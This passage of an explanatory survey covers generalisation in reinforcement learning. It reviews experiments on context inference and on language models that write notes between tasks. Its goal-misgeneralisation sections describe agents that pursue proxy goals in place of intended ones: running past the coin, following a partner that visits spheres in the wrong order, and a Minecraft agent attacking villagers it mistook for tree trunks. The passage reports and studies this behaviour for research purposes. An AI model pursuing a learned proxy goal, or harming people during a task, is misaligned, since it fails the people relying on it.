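| Drive up a steep hill | Engine power | 2 | 1,105 | 511 |
| Walk on four legs | Body mass | 58 | −21 | 62 |

Knowing the context helped most in the car task. The car's engine power could be negative, which reversed the effect of every action, and the agent could not tell this from the car's position and speed at any one moment. In the pole task, one behaviour worked at every time step, so knowing the context made almost no difference.

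The four-legged robot performed much worse when it received its exact mass, in both training and new contexts. Ndir and colleagues had expected this information to give the best possible performance, and they do not establish why it made performance worse. The network had to learn how the mass related to 27 other measurements and several joints, and it may have learned to use the mass poorly in the short training run. The form of the inferred description had developed along with the policy, much as the eight numbers did in rapid motor adaptation.

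Agents that infer their context still need suitable training contexts. The third agent scored 1.01 with pendulum lengths inside the training range and −0.03 with lengths outside it. On this scale, a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained only on the standard length scores 1. In the car task, an agent that learned to predict the car's movements before learning to drive did better in new contexts than one that learned both together.

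An agent that infers its conditions from experience also needs evidence before a mistake becomes serious. A walking robot can often detect a change in the ground within half a second and recover. If the first wrong move ends the episode, the agent has to be told about the conditions beforehand or remember them from an earlier attempt.

### Language models that keep notes between tasks

Language models can carry information between attempts as written notes. In *Connect the Dots* (June 2026), Chen, Shi and colleagues trained models on sequences of different tasks in the same environment. After each task, the model writes a short hint about what it has learned, and the system adds the hint to the model's instructions for the next task. Unlike the memory in RL², the hint can vary in length, and people can read it.

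One environment is a grid with holes, where the buttons A, B, C and D each move the agent in a different direction. Which button moves in which direction changes between environments, and the model does not know this at the start. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, the first move has a 75% chance of ending the task. More reasoning cannot avoid this risk, but the model can discover what the buttons do and write it down for the next task.

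The training method is a variant of GRPO that gives each attempt credit for later success. An attempt's return is the average reward from its own task and all the tasks after it. Suppose one sequence earns rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and another earns 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their first attempts have returns of 0.75 and 0.25, so training favours the one that failed, which may have helped later attempts by revealing what the buttons do. The method compares only attempts at the same position in the sequence, since later tasks are easier for a model with good notes. In early experiments, giving the whole sequence one combined reward did not train the model effectively in this environment.

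Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on sequences of four tasks. Its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The increase on the first task shows that the model became better at the game in general. The gap between the two tasks also widened, from 10 percentage points to 31, which suggests that it learned to make better use of experience. The same pattern appeared on larger grids and in sequences of eight tasks.

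Evidence of transfer to other kinds of environment is more limited. After training only on the grid game, the model improved at combining elements in an alchemy game and at tasks that used simulated computer commands. However, it did no better on later command tasks than on earlier ones. These tasks had little in common, so notes from one may have been of little use in the next. When the model repeated the same task, its later attempts did improve.

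The team then trained a model with 27 billion parameters on three harder problems: discovering equations from data, controlling a moving system, and finding efficient routes across a grid. Before training, the model did worse on later route-finding tasks than on the first, so its own notes and the extra map information had made it less effective. After training, it did better on later tasks and came close to Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model, on all three problems. Qwen3.8-Max used a low reasoning setting and had not received the same specialised training, so the result does not show that the smaller model adapts as well in general.

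## Experiments on which goal a trained agent pursues in new settings

A trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue a goal other than the intended one, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, in a CoinRun level where the coin has been moved from its position in training, the agent may dodge every obstacle and run straight past the coin. Goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or moves at random.

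An agent can learn the wrong goal when two goals earn the same reward throughout training, as seeking the coin and running to the right do in ordinary CoinRun levels. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans with a biased idea of what earns reward, a better model of the world may only make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

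Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents with PPO on modified Procgen games, then changed one regularity that had held in training.

| Game | In training | In the test | Usual behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Runs to the end and often misses the coin |
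| Maze | Cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Goes to the gem in 89% of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collects all the keys before opening the last chests |

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents far more likely to pursue it. Such a small share can be enough because both goals earn the same reward in the other 98%, so those levels don't favour ignoring the coin. In the maze, the cheese had to appear across quite a large region before agents stopped relying on its usual location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the two goals "distinguishing" and studies a training objective that minimises a policy's largest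 shortfall from the best achievable return.

In the gem test, neither choice is clearly wrong, because the training reward did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. In keys and chests, by contrast, the agent earned reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was useful, but in the test half of them were useless. Some agents also tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to value keys partly because they come across keys more often than they earn the reward.

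One trained system can also contain two different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic, which PPO trains alongside the policy to predict reward, gave its highest predictions near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The team then let agents walk through that wall. A policy that sought the place with the highest predicted reward would have stopped there, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

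### Following the wrong leader

The reward in these games was correct, but the researchers had chosen the levels to produce the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that arose in an agent built for another purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

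Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included every penalty. The agent had never been rewarded for following itself, but the partner had always been right in training, so following it had always led the agent to the correct spheres.

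When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill did less damage, because an agent that does nothing collects few penalties. Many of the paper's other examples were deliberately constructed, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how often it does.

### Why the simpler goal may come first

Running to the right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a mathematical reason why simple policies come first. They analyse an idealised learner that weighs all possible policies in the light of n rollouts. Leaving out smaller terms, it favours the policies with the lowest value of

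n × regret + λ log n

Regret is the gap between the best possible average return and the policy's average return. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity and is lower when a wider range of network parameters produces nearly the same performance.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a λ of 5, while a complex one has a regret of 0.01 and a λ of 20. The learner favours the simple policy until it has about 1,200 rollouts, and the complex one after that. If the two policies have the same regret, as with the two goals in CoinRun, more rollouts of the same kind never lead the learner to favour the more complex one.

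Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on a small grid where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. Over training, the agent first learned to move up and left with equal probability. It then learned to head reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and later to go directly to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while estimated complexity rose. The mathematics describes an idealised learner rather than ordinary gradient training, so the experiment supports the analogy between the two in one simple world. It also suggests that the goal an agent pursues can depend on when training stops.

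### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger study of how training history shapes an agent's goals. Their agents moved through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes, which they saw as images. Each maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the episode, and lost 0.1 points for every other step.

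The team trained one agent on each of the 12 objects, then trained copies of each agent further on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training and 108 in all. The tests offered two objects at once, a situation these agents had never met. The researchers added green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent attempted 100 mazes with every pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

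To test whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. As with the reward model in RLHF, the difference between two scores determines how often one option should win. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores imply that it should pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct. This average also covers 190 further agents, most of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

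The preferences followed several patterns:

- **Salience.** Shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The rule has exceptions, since an agent trained on red diamonds cared more about red than about diamonds.
- **Persistence.** An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
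- **Blocking.** An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.
- **Order.** Reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they did not.

The gem experiment by Langosco and colleagues used a different network and compared only one colour with one shape, which may explain why it seems to contradict the result on shape. The red diamonds show that the outcome can depend on which colour and shape are compared.

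The term "blocking" comes from experiments on animal learning. An animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Similarly, an agent that already approaches red objects reaches red crosses from the start, so it has less to gain from learning about their shape.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history without running the agent. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

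1. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The object's value is v = φ·Sw, where w holds the ten numbers and the matrix S controls how quickly each feature gains value and how features affect one another.
2. The predicted chance of reaching a single object is p = exp(v) / (1 + exp(v)). If the maze contains two objects, the other one's exp(v) joins the denominator.
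3. The method simulates training by changing w to increase p + τh(p). The entropy h(p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the parameter τ stops p from reaching 1.
4. The final w from one stage becomes the starting point for the next.
5. The researchers compare the predicted choices with the real ones and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w, which together amount to 57 numbers shared by all the agents.

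With no second object in training, each simulated step changes w by

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The value v stops changing when it reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. Every step is in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so training on one object changes the value of another in proportion to their similarity. The linear compliment policy follows the same rule, but here the researchers estimate the similarity from behaviour.

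A simplified version, in which all values start at zero and features do not affect one another, shows how blocking occurs. Training raises the goal's total value to 1.43 and divides the increase between its two features according to their strengths. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross.

Training on red diamonds gives red a value of 0.81 and diamond 0.63. A red cross therefore starts the second stage with a value of 0.81 and has only 0.63 left to gain. Cross gains 8.9/13.4 of that increase, or 0.42, and red gains the remaining 0.21.

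| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Diamond keeps its value in the second row because the second stage contains no diamonds. If these agents choose between a blue cross and a red plus, the agent trained only on red crosses picks the cross 50% of the time and the plus 31%. The agent trained first on red diamonds picks the cross 29% of the time and the plus 52%. Blocking is even stronger with all the fitted numbers, and the value of cross falls from about 1.63 to 0.28.

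Brown and Young measured the method's error by the KL divergence between real and predicted choices. The error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely and 0.204 for considering only the last training stage. Fitting separate feature values to each agent's actual choices, which takes 2,980 numbers, reduced the error only to 0.125. The method's error was nearly the same, 0.153, on training histories left out of the fitting. When fitted to agents with one stage of training, the method predicted the choices of agents with two stages less well, with an error of 0.185, but still far better than chance.

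A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, with an error of 0.153. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, though it matters in particular cases.

The study covers one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages, with one training run per agent. The method also assumes an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects built from a colour and a shape, but nobody has a comparable list of features for the situations in which language models are used. Brown and Young hope to extend the approach to such models, but so far their results show only that training history can predict preferences in a simple world.

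### Inside maze-solving networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that Langosco's team had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after accounting for path length.

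About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. The team replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones recorded in other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

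Changing just one of 32,768 activations often redirected the agent to the matching part of the maze. This control was only partial and worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways the team had not found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) observed a similar bias towards the top-right corner in another maze network.

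*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a later experiment with a game in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to reach a gem. With all the locks removed, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Its network represented targets differently from the one in the earlier experiment, using the same channels for every target, with their level of activation indicating which one came next. Adding a constant to all the activations in one layer made the agent choose the green key 94% of the time and left its ability to navigate largely intact.

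These edits can push a network into states that never occur naturally, so a successful edit does not prove that the network normally chooses its target in the same way. The thesis also relies mostly on one saved version of one small network. *MultiSTEVE-1s* provides 140 variants of a Minecraft agent for broader tests. The original agent had attacked villagers standing under leaves because it mistook the villagers for tree trunks.

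### Goals or bundles of habits

Shah and colleagues count a task as an agent's goal if the agent's behaviour performs it well, whether or not the network represents it internally. Under this definition, an agent that only follows a collection of habits, such as "turn right at a junction" or "approach anything red", still has a goal if those habits perform a task well.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a test of whether an agent's path is better explained by an attempt to reach some square or by an arbitrary rule for each position. In a small grid, a path to the goal's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a path from an agent that had memorised its moves and then got lost. But the researchers had to list every possible goal in advance, which is impractical in a complex environment.

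Coherent preferences are limited evidence that an agent has a goal. They show that the agent does not choose at random and that its choices between some pairs of objects predict its choices between others. But an agent with a separate reflex of fixed strength to approach each feature would also have coherent preferences. Latent policy gradients describe such an agent, and they predict the actual choices well without assuming any planning. Coherence also does not show whether an agent would take a long detour to reach the object it prefers.

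Editing the network provides a better test. When Mini and colleagues changed one activation, the agent often found its way through the maze to a different location. Fixed habits for particular junctions can't easily explain this, because the agent used the same navigation skill to reach a new target.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* studied an agent trained on Craftax, a simplified game in the style of Minecraft. The researcher could predict the agent's likely goals from its internal activations no better than from its observations alone, and editing those activations did not redirect it. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights with weights from a copy trained on another task did make it pursue that task. The researcher thinks this strengthened reflexes tied to particular tasks, and found no sign of long-term planning that could serve different goals.

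*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning algorithm inside a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Some of the network's channels hold the planned movements of the boxes. However, the network failed on an enlarged 40-by-40 level because it could not extend the plan beyond 10 to 15 squares.

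## Reinforcement learning compared with imitation in language models

Most of the game and robot agents described so far learned from reward alone. Developers can also train language models to imitate examples, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether models trained with SFT merely memorise their examples while those trained with reinforcement learning gain skills that carry over to new contexts. Much of the dispute is about whether studies comparing the two methods gave both equally good data.

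### One rule in training, another in the test

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model has to combine the numbers on four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contained at least one of them. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It trained with compass commands such as "northeast", while the test required relative ones such as "slightly left". Each prompt stated the current rule.

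The model was Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. It first needed some SFT, because otherwise it wrote long, unstructured answers and reinforcement learning did not improve it. One copy of the resulting model then received more SFT on expert answers, and another received reinforcement learning with PPO. The table shows their scores under the unfamiliar rule after equal amounts of compute.

| Task | Starting point | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
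|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

According to the captions, the navigation scores are the share of correct steps. With street images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

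Reinforcement learning did better in all four cases, but in the card game it raised success only from 11.5% to 15.0%, or seven more solved hands in 200. That gain also depended on repeated tries. A program flagged wrong formulas so the model could try again, and a hand counted as solved if any try succeeded. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning raised success under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points when the program checked up to ten answers, but by only 0.48 points when it checked one. Some of what carried over may therefore have been skill at correcting rejected answers.

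The gains were larger when only the appearance changed. After training on black suits, the model's success on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 13.7% with SFT. Chu and colleagues also trained the model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities. The percentages they report correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after reinforcement learning and 2 after SFT. The gain from reinforcement learning is too large to be due to chance, but the loss from SFT was only one route.

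Reinforcement learning also made the model better at recognising the cards. The reward deducted 1.5 points for misreading a card, so training directly encouraged this improvement, though Chu and colleagues describe it as a by-product of reinforcement learning's ability to generalise. Reinforcement learning did not restore performance when it started from a model that extensive SFT had left with less than 1% accuracy under the new navigation rule.

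### Mathematics training and other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects. They compared more than 20 publicly available models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. Since these models differed in many other ways, the team then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, one with SFT to imitate correct solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, and the other with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a reward for correct final answers.

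Each figure in the table is an average over four tests. The SFT column is for the version that imitated solutions with long written reasoning.

| Type of test | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

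(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

SFT on mathematics helped with some other kinds of reasoning but lowered the programming score from 29.7 to 21.9, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6. The two methods differed most on the tests in the last row. On a test of following instructions, SFT reduced the score from 69.2 to 42.3, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 70.0.

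Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. On the last group of tests, this index is 29% for reinforcement learning. But relative gains give great weight to tests with low starting scores, and 88% of this result comes from one test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without that test, the index would be about 5%. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that reinforcement learning avoided damage than it does that practice in mathematics improved conversation.

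### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Losing old skills while learning new ones is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation does because the model learns from answers it already gives.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 30% of the time, B 10% and C 60%, and both A and B are correct. If reinforcement learning removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, the model gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. The KL divergence from the original policy is then log(1/0.4), or 0.92. SFT on examples that always answer B produces a divergence of 2.30. If the examples always use a correct answer that the model originally gave once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 6.9.

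The first result is the smallest divergence possible for a policy that is always correct. For any such policy q and original policy p,

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to correct answers) − log(probability of a correct answer under p)

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero only if q keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues extend this argument to repeated policy-gradient updates. Each update in effect discards the current policy's wrong answers and fits the policy to the rest. Under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy.

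Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Answers also tend to become less varied during reinforcement learning, so the model in the example might end up giving only A. Its divergence would then be 1.20, above the minimum but still well below that of the model that learned to give only B.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. They used no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. Among models that had learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before on older tests, while the scores of those trained with SFT fell much more. The SFT examples came from other models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science,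 so they may have contained many answers that Qwen would rarely have given.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classifies images. For a picture of a digit, any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 can be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to recognise clothing. The team trained it further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

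On the digit task, the KL divergence between the old and new policies accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In language models, KL divergence accounted for less of the variation, 71%. A developer can calculate this divergence from the new task alone, without testing every old skill.

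One control separates the effect of the training data from that of the algorithm. For each digit, the team calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the original network's answers, then trained on it with SFT. This version forgot less than reinforcement learning did. The control was possible only because each image has just ten possible labels, whereas no one can list every correct answer to a question in ordinary language. But SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning preserved old skills as well as reinforcement learning did.

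Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues used the science questions to test whether this explains why it causes less forgetting. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on both correct and incorrect answers from other models caused about as much as SFT. In this task, forgetting depended more on the source of the answers than on whether training used wrong ones.

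These results do not explain why a large divergence on a new task damages old skills. The theory also gives little reason to expect the two methods to produce different results when only one response is correct, because both then train the model towards the same policy. Each step in the navigation task by Chu and colleagues has one correct command, although the rest of the model's response can vary.

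### Prompts that never change

In the card game, every training prompt gave the same values for face cards, so a model could ignore the sentence stating them and still do well in training, much like a CoinRun agent that never needs to look for the coin. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that such fixed prompts cause much of the apparent memorisation.

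They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban models learned to play using the commands up, down, left and right. In one test, the prompt told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. In a second, "fake" test, the prompt gave the same instruction but the program accepted only the old commands. A model that had lost the ability to solve puzzles would fail both tests, while one that ignored the instruction would pass the second.

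The table shows the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses the test rule from Chu and colleagues.

| Training | Sokoban, numbers required | Sokoban, fake test | Cards, face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0% | 93% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 0% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT with written reasoning | 80% | 3% | 90% | 86% |
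| SFT with reasoning and varied prompts | 98% | 0% | 93% | 89% |
| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

After SFT on answers only, the model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the new commands. Llama showed the same pattern in both tasks, but Qwen did not show it in the card game, where it passed only 1% of the fake tests.

Lin and colleagues varied the Sokoban prompts by replacing the four commands with random words in each example, so the model had to read the prompt to know what to write. This solved the problem in Sokoban but did not help with the card rule from Chu and colleagues, where success stayed at 7%. That rule also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training examples never included. Training on examples with written reasoning raised success to 86%.

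The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each question and kept the correct ones. The best SFT results therefore relied indirectly on reinforcement learning.

With written reasoning and fixed prompts, neither method was consistently better. SFT scored higher in every column of the table that measures success under a new rule. But when Sokoban used arbitrary symbols as commands, Qwen succeeded 22% of the time after SFT and 55% after reinforcement learning. The comparison may understate what reinforcement learning can do, since Llama solved only 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after that training, compared with 99% after SFT with reasoning. All the scores are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the version of each model that did best on average across the tests.

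Fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning runs by Chu and colleagues also used one rule throughout and still improved under another. The amount of training may have contributed. Reinforcement learning uses computing power to generate attempts as well as to learn from them. By the formula Chu and colleagues use to equalise computing, SFT therefore trained on about three times as many tokens in the card game. Lin and colleagues found that success under new instructions often rose briefly at the start of SFT and then collapsed, so a shorter run might have done less damage.

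They also added a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. This improved performance under new instructions, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' account, but varied prompts helped more.

### How many examples, and of what difficulty

Reinforcement learning also affects which problems a model learns from. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (February 2026) studied models that process both images and text. They attribute part of reinforcement learning's better generalisation to an implicit filter that favours problems of medium difficulty, according to a summary by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*.

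GRPO filters training problems by difficulty, because a group of attempts that are all right or all wrong produces no update. Very easy and very hard problems therefore have little effect, whereas ordinary SFT trains on every example it receives.

Hou and colleagues examined the number and source of the training examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. During reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each question, whereas the usual SFT dataset contains one correct answer per question. The team therefore built SFT datasets that matched reinforcement learning in four ways.

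| What the SFT dataset matched | Approximate number of examples | Result on tasks outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| Questions solved at least once in reinforcement learning | 10,000 | Better than the row above |
| Number of correct attempts | 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| Number of all attempts, right or wrong | 138,000 | About equal to reinforcement learning |

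The second dataset gave better results than the first, although it was a third smaller. It left out questions that the model could not solve during reinforcement learning, which fits the idea that this filtering is useful. The last dataset included about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, but Hou and colleagues suggest that these still contained correct intermediate steps. In the mid-training experiment by RRV and colleagues, by contrast, training on varied solutions with wrong answers made the model worse. Here the wrong attempts were added to 39,000 correct ones.

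The source of the examples also mattered. With one example per question, answers from the Qwen2.5-7B model already trained with reinforcement learning worked better than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a 70/30 mix of the two worked better than either. With 138,000 examples, a 90/10 mix worked best, and SFT then did better than reinforcement learning on tasks outside mathematics. When the team repeated the large experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best SFT model only equalled reinforcement learning, averaging 42.6 against 42.5.

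SFT had a considerable advantage in these comparisons because most examples in the winning mix came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning, whereas reinforcement learning had to start from an untrained model's attempts. The result resembles the earlier distillation experiments, where students matched or exceeded their teacher. This result shows that imitation can reproduce a policy that generalises well, but not that imitation could have found that policy.

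### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include more uncommon ways of solving problems. They asked another model, Qwen3-32B, to label the methods in each training answer. It identified 138 methods, of which a few were very common and many were rare. The datasets had one, two, four or eight answers per question, and those with more answers covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on the larger datasets also used these methods more often on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and solved more questions with them.

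This evidence is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of rare methods. The team counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A method that appeared 20 times in the smallest dataset would probably pass that threshold in a dataset eight times as large, even if it remained just as rare. Larger datasets also contain more examples of common methods. A stronger test would keep the number of examples fixed and change only the share that use rare methods.

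The team also analysed a very small Transformer mathematically. Each question has K correct solutions. The SFT examples use one of them often and the others rarely, and each test question allows only one solution. Reinforcement learning succeeds on nearly all of the test questions. SFT succeeds when the allowed solution makes up at least 1/log K of its examples for a question, but is right at most half the time when that solution makes up 1/K or less.

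With 100 solutions, these limits are about 22% and 1%. At most four solutions can each make up 22% of the examples, so the theorem does not guarantee success with many rare ones. In the model, reinforcement learning also uses the exact average reward over every possible answer, whereas real training may never sample a very rare solution.

### Answer format or lost ability

Forgetting alone cannot explain several of the lowest scores in these studies. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%. Three of the SFT models by Hou and colleagues scored between 0.7% and 1.2% on it, although they solved 73% to 75% of MATH-500 problems. Their scores were probably this low because the scoring program could not find answers in the required format.

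Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may also come from learning to state an answer clearly at the end. The score on MMLU-Pro rose from 9.2% to 45.7%, and scores on two other tests that started low rose by 32 and 27 points. These three tests account for about 8 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average over 12 tasks.

The study by Huan and colleagues has a similar problem. In HaluEval, a model judges whether an answer contains invented information, so guessing should be right about half the time. The two SFT models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, and even the untrained model scored only 35.7%. Without this test, the SFT average in the last row of their table would be 27.4 instead of 21.1, still far below the untrained model's 49.0. The lower score for following instructions is also a real loss, because that test measures how well a model does what the prompt says.

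The results by Chu and colleagues raise different doubts. Both navigation rules use the same command to move forward, so a model that kept its old compass directions would still get those steps right. A score of 1.3% of steps is therefore surprisingly low, and would be easier to explain if it referred to whole routes, as one passage in the paper's appendix suggests. A printed example of the card prompt is also inconsistent. The task description gives the new values for face cards, but the answer format gives the old value of 10. If the real test prompts had the same error, some failures may have come from following the answer format.

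Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that lower benchmark scores can reflect formatting, so they also compared the models' internal activations on unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the same structure as the original model, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained with SFT scored 0.56. SFT had thus changed more than the form of the answers. But changes in activations do not reliably show how much ability a model has lost. In the last group of tests by Huan and colleagues, the internal shift was nearly the same for both methods (36.9 and 38.2), although their average scores were 53.2 and 21.1.

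The fake tests by Lin and colleagues separate the two explanations better, because they score the same skill under two answer formats. Their Sokoban results show that a model can score 0% even when its skill is nearly intact. A user who asked for numbers would still have received a useless answer, but varied prompts were enough to fix this.

### What comes from the algorithm and what from the data

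Imitation does not have to produce memorisation, and the training data explain more of the measured differences than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning does. For Qwen2.5-7B under the card rule from Chu and colleagues, adding written reasoning to the SFT examples raised success from 6% to 86%, compared with 80% for reinforcement learning. SFT also stopped forgetting more than reinforcement learning when it was trained on ideal labels or on a reinforcement-trained model's answers.

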